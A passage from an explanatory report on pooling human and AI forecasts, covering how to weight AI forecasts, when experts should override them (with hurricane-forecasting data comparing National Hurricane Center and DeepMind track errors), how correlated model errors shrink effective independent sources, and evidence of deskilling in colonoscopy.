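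The advantage over a majority vote was 10.4 points on 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where the AI was a statistical model. It was 4.5 points on 422 questions from ForecastBench, where the AI was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), which was given market prices. The human forecasters in both were members of the public recruited online. With experts instead, the tree might have outperformed the AI, but no one has tested this.

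An agency with an AI this much better than its staff would therefore lose accuracy by using the tree. It might accept the loss if the law or its own rules require a person to approve each decision, since the tree guarantees this approval. The tree is also a poor way to produce forecasts, because it treats 51% and 99% as the same "yes".

It does allow some control over which mistakes are more common. An agency that is more worried about missing an emergency than about a false alarm can have the AI answer "yes" whenever it estimates at least a 20% chance. At the extremes, if the AI always answers "yes", the combined answer is "yes" when either person says "yes", and if it always answers "no", both people have to say "yes".

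### When pooling fails

Learned weights are reliable only if forecasters' future accuracy resembles their past accuracy. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (2026) recounts that when researchers at the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub weighted models by past accuracy, the pools did well on deaths, where the models' accuracy was good and stable, but less well on cases, where a model that was accurate one week could be poor the next. In pools of human and AI forecasts, the most obvious source of instability is a new version of the AI, which can immediately make years of accuracy scores out of date.

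A slightly wrong weight costs little. The pool's Brier score rises by

(weight used − best weight)² × average squared gap between the forecasts

In the earlier example of an AI and a weaker expert, the best weight on the expert was 0.2 and the average squared gap between their forecasts was 0.04. Using a weight of 0.3 instead adds 0.0004 to the score, a quarter of the 0.0016 by which pooling could reduce it. After replacing its AI, an agency can keep the old weights for a while if the new version's forecasts are similar to the old one's. If they are very different, it should treat the new version as a forecaster without a record.

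The same formula gives the number of resolved questions an agency needs to benefit from estimating its own weights. With N independent questions, chance errors in the estimated weight worsen the pool's expected score by roughly that score divided by N, or 0.073/N in the example. With 30 questions the loss is about 0.0024, so on average the agency would do better to use the AI alone. Pooling breaks even at about 46 questions. At 100, the loss is 0.0007, and a little over half of the gain from pooling remains. Questions about the same drought or election provide less information than the same number of independent questions, so an agency will usually need more. Shrinkage reduces the loss but does not remove it.

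Private copying is harder to notice. Suppose an expert would have said 40% and the AI says 80%. Their average should be 60%. If the expert first asks a chatbot built on the same model and moves halfway towards its answer, the expert submits 60% and the average becomes 70%. The AI's weight in the average has risen from a half to three quarters, though nobody chose to change it. Copying can also go the other way, if an AI that searches the internet finds the agency's last published forecast.

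Staff can prevent some of this by asking experts to submit their forecasts before they consult any AI, and by blocking market prices and the agency's own forecasts from the AI's searches. They should also track the average gap between the experts' forecasts and the AI's. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, that gap fell by more than 40% once the models could see the other forecast. If the agency's gap narrows sharply and the questions have not become easier, staff should find out what the experts and the AI have been reading.

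## Letting experts adjust the AI's forecast: the case of hurricanes

An agency can also issue the AI's forecast by default and let an expert change it when there is a good reason. The expert then has full control over a few forecasts and no influence on the rest, whereas pooling by a fixed rule gives the expert the same weight on every question. Overriding has an advantage if experts can tell which forecasts need changing.

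### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review found that formulas did at least as well as clinicians, also gave the classic argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague hears that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare, so the colleague should lower the forecast.

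The example is persuasive because the fact is certain, almost settles the question and is missing from the formula. Few facts that experts know about a war or a famine meet all three conditions. An analyst who raises the AI's forecast of a coup because of a general's angry speech may be counting the speech twice, since the AI's data probably already included it.

People also tend to see exceptions where there are none. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who could override a formula did so too often, and that their changes were wrong more often than right. They thought clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it less often, but researchers had hardly tested this.

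Business forecasting provides more data, because in many firms a computer forecasts sales and a planner adjusts the figure. A 2009 study by Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of them, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts worse. A likely reason is that planners make a large change only when they know something specific, such as a coming promotion. Downward changes helped much more often than upward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales. A relief agency might have a different bias, since staff who fear missing a famine may raise too many forecasts. It should therefore check its upward and downward changes separately.

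### How the official hurricane forecast is made

Every year, the US National Hurricane Center compares its forecasts with those of its models, so its record is unusually good evidence of what experts add. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the process and the results for 2025. During a storm, the Center issues a forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

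Forecasters have three hours to prepare each update, and some traditional models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers, don't finish in time. The noon run of the main American model finishes at about 4 p.m., an hour after the official forecast goes out. Forecasters therefore use its 6 a.m. run and shift the result to match the storm's actual position and strength at noon.

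The Center also combines the models' forecasts, either by simple averaging or with a corrected consensus, which weights each model by its past performance and adjusts for its usual errors. A forecaster then decides how far to follow the combined forecasts and the individual models, so the official forecast overrides many forecasts at once. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, told AFP that specialists use their experience to judge which models best capture a given storm (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026).

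The Center began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025. The most successful came from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) explains that the developers trained the model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. It can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute. In 2025 it generated 50 scenarios at a time, and the Center compared their average with its own forecast.

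Forecasters do not fully understand why the model works. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said this made him a little uncomfortable. Not knowing why the model works also makes its forecasts harder to override, because a forecaster can't easily tell whether a forecast already reflects a particular fact.

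Knowing what goes into the model is a partial substitute. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the model's only information about current conditions is a snapshot of the atmosphere from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Google DeepMind gives the resolution as squares 28 km wide, and the eye of a hurricane can be narrower than that. A forecaster with a fresh reading from an aircraft inside the storm therefore has information the model lacks, which is about as close as weather forecasting comes to a broken-leg case.

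### Track and strength in 2025

The table shows the average track error in 2025, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Track error is the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions. The averages leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, which occurred before DeepMind's model was available.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
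|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The model outperformed the official Atlantic forecast from 12 to 72 hours, with an error 18% lower at 60 and 72 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues describe it as slightly better, which understates the difference. In the eastern Pacific, the model clearly outperformed the official forecast from 48 to 120 hours, with an error 27% lower at 96 hours. The samples are small, though. The five-day figures come from 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same few storms.

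In the Atlantic in 2025, forecasters' track errors were 6% to 7% smaller than those of the corrected consensus at 48 to 72 hours, but 4% larger at five days. Over 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts and the best pools were about equally accurate. Forecasters may have done better against the pools in 2025 because they could consult DeepMind's model, which the Center did not add to any of its pools until 2026.

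With hindsight, the forecasters should have followed the model more closely, but they had good reason to be careful in its first season. The European Centre also had an AI model in 2025. Local 10 reports that it was excellent at predicting storms' tracks but no better at predicting their strength than a simple projection from past storms. Because of its training data, it predicted that hurricanes would weaken faster than they did. A forecaster who had relied on both AI models for everything would have badly underestimated some storms.

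Forecasters predicted storm strength about as accurately as DeepMind's model in the Atlantic and more accurately in the eastern Pacific. In the Atlantic, the model was better by 0.5 to 0.8 knots from 36 to 60 hours ahead, while the official forecast was better by 1 knot at 12 hours and 1.5 knots at five days. At the other times they were nearly equal. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at all eight times, by 0.7 to 2.7 knots. The broken-leg argument would predict the forecasters' lead at 12 hours in both oceans, because a storm's present structure matters most in the next few hours and forecasters can see it in aircraft and satellite data.

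### Rapid strengthening and Hurricane Melissa

The most dangerous errors occur when a storm strengthens rapidly, which the Center defines as a rise of at least 30 knots (35 mph) in maximum wind speed within 24 hours. People who have prepared for a weak storm may then have a day or less to prepare for a major hurricane. The Center scores these forecasts with a critical success index:

Index = correct alarms / (correct alarms + missed events + false alarms)

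Suppose ten storms strengthen rapidly and the Center forecasts this for eight storms, six of them correctly. There are six correct alarms, four missed events and two false alarms, so the index is 6/(6 + 4 + 2) = 0.5. A perfect record would score 1.

For storms from 2023 to 2025 that strengthened rapidly, the official forecasts detected more of the events and had a higher index than the models they were compared with. Those models probably do not include DeepMind's, because it was available for only part of one season and Cangialosi and colleagues do not mention it in any of their three-year comparisons. The result is therefore good evidence that forecasters improved on the older models, but no evidence that they were better than DeepMind's.

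Local 10 reports that in 2025 the set of scenarios from DeepMind's model gave better probabilities of rapid strengthening two to three days ahead than other models did, but performed poorly at shorter lead times. This suggests that forecasters could sensibly rely on the model for early warning and on their own observations in the last day. Google changed the model's storm tracker in September, which may have affected these results.

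Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, is the best example of forecasters and AI doing well together. The Center forecast nearly three days ahead that it would strike at Category 5, the highest category. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that the Center's forecasters cited the DeepMind model as a reason for their confidence. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that the official forecasts of Melissa's strength had smaller errors than those of every model up to 96 hours ahead. DeepMind's model predicted the storm's track as well as the official forecasts did, or slightly better.

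One storm is not enough to show that the combination is generally better, and the forecasters also made mistakes that year. They underestimated how much Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it reached Mexico, and they predicted that Jerry would strengthen, but it did not.

### The 2026 season and the Center's claim

DeepMind's model continued to predict storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that, up to 6 September, the model's five-day track errors were as much as 30% lower than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model and the official forecast were about equally accurate on storm strength, and the corrected consensus was the most accurate. In mid-October, Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created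 Equal* (2026) reported that the model was still ahead of the official track forecast in both oceans.

DeepMind's model added to its reputation with Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October. Traditional models initially predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana or Mississippi and arrive at least a day later than it did. DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, and its forecast of the location was the most accurate.

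These figures are preliminary. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled the comparisons with the official forecast. Google DeepMind lists him, Cangialosi and Martinez as co-authors of its paper on the model, so they are not entirely independent judges. The Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane in 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), although the Pacific had a record number of storms. The Center published its full report on 2025 at the end of March 2026, so its report on this season is probably months away.

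In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett said that over many storms the Center's official forecast was the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". For Atlantic tracks from 2023 to 2025, the official forecast did beat every model that ran throughout those years. In the 2025 figures, however, DeepMind's model had a smaller track error than the official forecast at seven of the eight lead times in the Atlantic and six of the eight in the eastern Pacific. The preliminary figures for 2026 also contradict Hogsett's claim. He was right that nobody should judge a model by one storm, but these figures are averages over whole seasons or most of one.

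Forecasters who can see the better forecast still do worse, for reasons that are not obvious. Pooling is part of the explanation. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the DeepMind team's paper in *Nature*, found that adding the model to a weighted pool improved the pool substantially, but a pool may still give its best member too little weight. In a simple average of six models, for example, the best one counts for only a sixth. Forecasters may also deliberately hold back.

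### Accuracy given up for steadiness

A model can move a storm's forecast track a long way in one update and move it back in the next. Forecasters prefer to change the official forecast gradually, in case the model's shift is temporary. Local 10 reports that the National Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady.

A simple rule shows the trade-off. Suppose forecasters always move a fraction k of the way from their last forecast to the model's latest one:

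new forecast = last forecast + k × (model's latest forecast − last forecast)

Suppose k is one half and the model's forecast landfall moves 60 miles east. If the model's forecast stays there, the official forecast moves 30 miles east at once and is 45 miles from where it started after six hours and 52.5 miles after twelve. If the model is right, the official forecast is less accurate than the model's for those twelve hours. If the model's forecast returns to its old position after six hours, the official forecast moves 30 miles east and then comes back, while anyone following the model sees two jumps of 60 miles.

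Changing the forecast gradually can improve accuracy if most of the model's jumps are random, because blending its latest run with earlier ones cancels some of the error, just as averaging several runs of an AI forecaster does. But when most jumps reflect new information, gradual changes delay the forecast's response to it. If the official forecast tends to move further in the same direction at the next update, forecasters are reacting too slowly.

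Compared with the older models, the official forecasts seem to have lost little accuracy by being steadier. Cangialosi and colleagues compared forecasts made about four and five days ahead from 2023 to 2025. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts were at least as accurate as the five models and pools they were compared with, and changed less from one update to the next than any of them. The comparison again did not include DeepMind's model.

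Evacuations are the main reason to accept some loss of accuracy. Moving a city's population takes a long time, and officials can't easily reverse the order. If the forecast takes a city out of danger in the morning and puts it back at night, they may cancel an evacuation and then have too little time to restart it. Residents who see the forecast swing back and forth may also stop believing it. (How likely a strike must be before officials order people to leave is a separate question.)

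Waiting is harder to justify as the storm approaches. The Center issues hurricane and storm-surge warnings about 36 hours before it expects dangerous conditions, so waiting one six-hour update to confirm a shift uses a sixth of the warning time. Forecasters have much more time to wait when the storm is four or five days away. DeepMind's lead in 2026 was also largest at four and five days, so part of it may be due to forecasters waiting to confirm shifts, but average errors alone aren't enough to determine how much.

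Hurricane Lowell, for example, passed close to Kauaʻi and Niʻihau, the westernmost main islands of Hawaii, in September 2026. In the 72 hours before its closest approach, its track shifted well to the east and put the islands at risk. DeepMind's track errors for the storm were much smaller on average than the official ones. But its forecasts of where Lowell would be at closest approach jumped about before settling, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had converged on the right track sooner.

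Both results can be true, because the average covers forecasts for every stage of the storm, while Franklin looked at successive forecasts for the time that mattered most to Hawaii. An agency should therefore give a separate score to the forecasts that people had to act on. But Lowell does not show that the model is always unsteady. Hogsett, who now runs the weather company HurriLab, described the AI models' forecasts of Isaias as consistent as well as accurate.

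### Logging and scoring overrides

The Center can measure what its forecasters add because it keeps both their forecasts and the models'. An agency that uses probabilities can do the same by subtracting the squared error of the issued forecast from that of the AI's original forecast. The result is the value of the override, which is positive if the change made the forecast more accurate. Over many similar cases in which the event happens with frequency p, the average is

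Average value = (AI's forecast − p)² − (issued forecast − p)²

The override therefore helps on average only if the issued forecast is closer to p than the AI's forecast was. Suppose experts repeatedly raise a forecast from 30% to 50%. The change improves the forecast if the events happen more than 40% of the time, the midpoint. If the events happen 36% of the time, the experts were right to raise the forecast but raised it too far, and the average value of the override is 0.06² − 0.14² = −0.016. Raising it only to 36% would have had a value of +0.0036.

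The formula also shows why small changes are rarely worth making. If the new forecast is exactly right, the average gain is the square of the change, so a change of 2 percentage points gains 0.0004 and a change of 20 points gains 0.04, a hundred times as much. The small change still takes an expert's time and can easily be in the wrong direction.

A practical rule follows from this:

1. Before anyone can change the AI's forecast, staff save it with the date and the version of the AI. They also save the pooled forecast, if there is one, because an override is worth little if a fixed pooling rule would have done as well.

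2. An expert may override the forecast only by naming a specific fact and its source, and explaining why the AI lacked that fact or misread it. The change should be at least ten percentage points. A general feeling that the forecast is too low is not enough, although the expert can still contribute that opinion to a pool.

3. An expert who wants to limit a change for the sake of steadiness records two figures, their best estimate and the forecast to be published. The difference between the two scores is the price of steadiness.

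4. Once the outcomes are known, staff calculate the average value separately for increases and decreases, and for each kind of reason. They also look at the AI's worst errors that nobody overrode, and ask whether anyone had known the decisive fact.

5. If one kind of override clearly makes forecasts worse, the agency stops allowing it. If experts usually choose the right direction but go too far, it keeps only part of each change.

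Most agencies will wait a long time for clear results. In the example with a loss of 0.016, an agency would need nearly 600 independent overrides to shrink the margin of error to the size of the loss. Forecasts of quantities, such as cholera cases, usually need fewer, because each outcome shows how far off the forecast was, not just whether an event happened. Until then, the requirement to name a fact is the main protection against finding too many exceptions.

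Hurricane forecasts are also easier to score than famine forecasts, because a warning can't change a storm's course. When a warning may have prevented the event, staff can at least check whether the fact the expert cited was true and whether the AI had missed it. If overrides on routine questions don't improve the forecasts, the agency can stop them, but it will need another way to keep its forecasters in practice.

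## Shared errors and loss of skill

An agency can score all its forecasts and still miss two slow changes. Other institutions may be consulting the same few AI models, so they could all be wrong at once. The agency's own experts may also be losing the skill they need to check the AI.

### How many opinions several models are worth

Suppose a health ministry, a relief agency and a donor government each ask a different AI model about the risk of famine, and all three get a low estimate. The more often the models make the same mistakes, the weaker this agreement is as evidence that the risk is low.

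In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how similar AI models' forecasting errors are, using 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved on Metaculus between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Some models may have memorised outcomes from their training data, but the average was similar (0.78) without the 154 questions where this seemed most likely.

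A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of sources. Suppose n sources each have an average squared error of s, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r. The square of their summed errors contains n terms worth s on average and n(n − 1) terms worth rs. Dividing by n² gives the squared error of their average:

s × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Averaging independent sources would divide s by their number, so the n correlated sources are worth

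n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.2 they would be worth about 2.1. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.3 when r is 0.77. (Spiro gives 1.3 as the value for three models, but that is the limit for any number of them.)

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are, since errors on yes-or-no questions tend to be correlated even when forecasters reason differently. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in crowds, but those figures may come from other kinds of question. The models are also old, and Spiro told them to reply with a number and no reasoning. Current AI forecasters search for news, which could make their errors more varied if they find different articles, or more similar if they find the same ones.

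Newer measurements come from tasks other than forecasting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two AI-written answers.

| Models | Task | Average error correlation | Independent sources they are worth |
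|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro (Spiro) | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.20 | 2.8 |

When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare.

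The more accurate models in these studies shared more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across more than 350 models, even between models from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. When Hossain and colleagues allowed for question difficulty, judged by how the weaker models had done, the correlation between the strong models hardly changed on one dataset and fell only slightly on the other. This suggests that the overlap isn't mainly due to strong models failing only on the hardest questions. Some of the shared "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key, which would matter most for models that are right more than 90% of the time.

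Shared errors make a second warning system a weaker safety net. If two systems each miss a fraction m of emergencies, the chance that both miss the same one is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

With m at 10%, independent systems would both miss 1% of emergencies. With a correlation of 0.56, they would both miss about 6%.

### Finding models that make different mistakes

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to combine AI models' forecasts on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The researchers work at Mantic, which builds AI forecasters. They gave five models the same prepared research, so that differences in the forecasts would come from the models. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open OpenAI model with extra training on forecasting questions. The researchers compared all 101 ways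 of dividing five forecasts among the models, with no more than three from any one.

The best team used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but the best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

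The 1.7-point figure is a rough estimate. The study gives no margin of error, and the researchers chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, which favours any model that was lucky on a few of them. The study also allowed at most three forecasts per model, so no team could consist of a single model. A separate comparison without that limit still supports the main finding. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7.

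Sources need to be accurate as well as different, because a model that guesses at random also differs from the others. Hossain and colleagues added the five small open models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of sources from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same questions, a majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, while a vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time. The formula for the effective number assumes that all sources are equally accurate, so it exaggerates the value of weak ones.

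Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used a statistical rule to weight 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Douven fitted the rule to 160 older questions and tested it on 94 that had resolved after every model's training cutoff. The weighted combination scored 0.241 (lower is better), against 0.313 for a simple average. The weights tended to be larger for models with unusual errors rather than for accurate models, although with 15 models that pattern could be due to chance. The models could not search for news, and 0.241 is barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The study therefore gives an agency little reason to prefer unusual models over accurate ones.

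Results from tournaments also favour a small team of strong models. In its spring 2026 contest, Metaculus found that the best single AI system finished 4.5 points behind the team of professional forecasters, while teams of two to ten AI systems finished about 2 points behind. Much larger teams did worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* reports that, in a contest to rank new business ventures, a pool of all 20 models was less accurate than the best single model. An agency could start with two to four accurate models from different developers, then use its own resolved questions to find which are redundant.

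### Whether AI has changed crowd forecasts

Experts who privately consult the same AI can also share its errors, even if each submits a separate forecast. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first one after 1 February 2023.

The crowd's forecasts had moved slightly towards what the three AI models later forecast. They had also moved towards the true outcomes, as crowd forecasts do when news comes in, and the AI forecasts were often in the same direction. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the distance towards the AI forecasts, with an uncertainty range of −2.7% to 7.3%. Because this range includes zero, the study did not detect any spread of AI bias into the crowd's forecasts.

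The study could easily have missed an effect, since it had only about a 23% chance of detecting one of the size it estimated. Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need around 500 questions. A bigger problem is that the second forecast often came only a few months after ChatGPT's launch, so the result is weak evidence about forecasters who have now used AI for years. Metaculus's crowd also had little reason to copy the AI models, since it scored 0.084 on the 568 questions and the best of the three models scored 0.161, where lower is better. Five less experienced analysts in one office might be easier to influence.

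Spiro also compared the average errors of the crowd and the models in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns were similar, with a correlation of 0.87. For example, both overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points on average. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from the texts they learned from. If so, an AI is a poor check on mistakes that most experts already make. But the comparison covered only five areas, and the crowd and the models answered many of the same questions. If, by chance, few of the technological events happened, both would appear too optimistic about technology.

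### Doctors working without their AI

Forecasts made with AI can stay accurate while the people using it get worse at forecasting, so their loss of skill is hard to see in an agency's scores and shows only when they work without AI.

The best-known evidence comes from a study of four centres in Poland that examine patients' bowels for early signs of cancer (Budzyń et al., 2025; reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, which doctors had on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6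 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. The later group included more men, but this cannot explain the decline because men have adenomas more often. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

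A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
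|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After both groups lost access to it, neither was clearly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. In Poland, the estimated odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, with a margin of error from 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a growth fell by 7%, with a margin of error from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A moderate loss would fit both results. The timing also differed. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after that. If so, the Polish doctors had become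 less attentive rather than less knowledgeable. An agency whose AI breaks down for an afternoon would be in the same position as them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs confirming, which seems fair.

### What carries over to policy work

No comparable study of political or humanitarian forecasters seems to exist. The nearest, *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), examined financial analysts with access to a specialised AI platform. It found that AI could make forecasts less accurate when the analysts faced heavy workloads and demands for information. The likely cause was too much information, so the finding is a reason to limit how much AI output busy staff receive, not evidence that the analysts had lost a skill.

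The medical results apply most directly to tasks that depend on sustained attention, such as searching satellite images for burnt villages, and less directly to judging whether a ceasefire will hold. Doctors examine many patients, so a decline in their detection rate can show up within months, whereas a conflict analyst who makes 20 forecasts a year could get much worse before anyone noticed.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes two other studies that are closer to office work. In one, a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, and half of them were prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors in the code. The trial covered a single short task and measured failure to learn a skill rather than loss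 of one. It is still relevant to an agency that gives young analysts an AI on their first day, because they will later have to find errors.

The second study, from 2018, examined accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Similarly, an agency that has relied on software for its weekly price analysis for years could find that nobody remembers how to produce it by hand.

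### The case for letting skills go

People may also learn from AI. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline after AI was introduced, and the best doctors improved faster than before. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, so the study is weak evidence that AI taught them anything, but it does count against the idea that loss of skill is inevitable. Forecasters might learn in the same way if they saw which past cases the AI had used and later found out whether they or the AI had been right.

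Some skills are also not worth keeping. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, and most accept this because the device is usually right and a wrong turn soon becomes obvious. An agency can likewise stop calculating food-price trends by hand if a second program can check the result. In Tetlock's early study, experts' unaided forecasts of political events were often no better than simple rules, so experts may have little skill to lose on some questions.

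The argument is weaker where mistakes go unnoticed. Someone has to be able to tell that a harvest figure is out of date or that two droughts are not comparable, and people may learn to recognise such errors by doing the analysis themselves. An agency should decide which skills its staff need to check the AI or to keep working when it fails, and protect those skills. It does not have to preserve every task that analysts did before.

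### Practice, variety and the spread of forecasts

The agency should measure its analysts' unaided skill before it introduces AI, because it cannot obtain that baseline later. After that, it can randomly pick about one in ten routine questions for analysts to answer without AI. Sánchez recommends measuring doctors both with and without AI for the same reason.

Forecast scores vary too much to reveal a decline quickly, so practice rounds should include tasks with known answers, such as tracing a crop figure to its source. Suppose ten analysts each do 20 such tasks a year and get 80% right. The margin of error on the change from one year to the next is

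2 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.08

or eight percentage points. The rounds would therefore reveal a collapse within a year, but a gradual decline only over several. Whether practice also prevents the loss is unknown. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, as saying that there is no established solution yet.

An agency should guard against shared errors by adding different kinds of sources. If it already averages three AI models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, a fourth similar model would raise the effective number of sources from 1.18 to only 1.21. Adding an equally accurate expert instead would raise it to 1.31, if the expert's errors have a correlation of 0.6 with each model's and the expert's forecast counts for half of the average. A local official or a statistical model could serve the same purpose.

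The evidence should vary as well as the forecasters. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on AI forecasters, reports that giving each forecaster a different part of the evidence helped to prevent herding. Agencies that exchange forecasts should therefore state which model and main sources they used. Otherwise a minister may count warnings from five agencies as five separate opinions when they all came from the same model and the same report.

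Using different models can improve a shared forecast even if one agency's own forecast becomes slightly less accurate. Suppose two agencies' forecasts are averaged. If both use the same model, which scores 0.100, the average also scores 0.100. If one switches to a model that scores a worse 0.110, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average scores about 0.089. Because switching makes the agency's own forecast worse, it may not switch unless a coordinating body asks it to.

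Staff should also track how far experts' forecasts on the same question lie from one another. The spread matters because the formula for averaging two forecasts extends to any number of them:

score of the average forecast = average score of the experts − spread

Spread here means the average squared distance between each expert's forecast and the group's average. The invented figures below show what can happen when a whole team starts consulting the same chatbot.

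| | Experts working separately | Experts consulting one chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the experts | 0.150 | 0.135 |
| Spread | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Score of the average forecast | 0.120 | 0.130 |

The agency's forecast could get worse even if every expert became more accurate. The deliberately bad assistant in the 2023 trial had a similar effect once the researchers excluded the Bitcoin question.

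A narrower spread of expert forecasts may only mean that the questions have become easier, so staff should compare forecasts on the same kind of question, made equally far ahead of the outcome. If the spread has shrunk but the average forecast has not improved, they should ask the experts what sources they have been using. Once enough questions have resolved, staff can calculate the correlation between the experts' errors and check whether it has risen since the AI was introduced.

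## Famine early warning as a joint human and AI process

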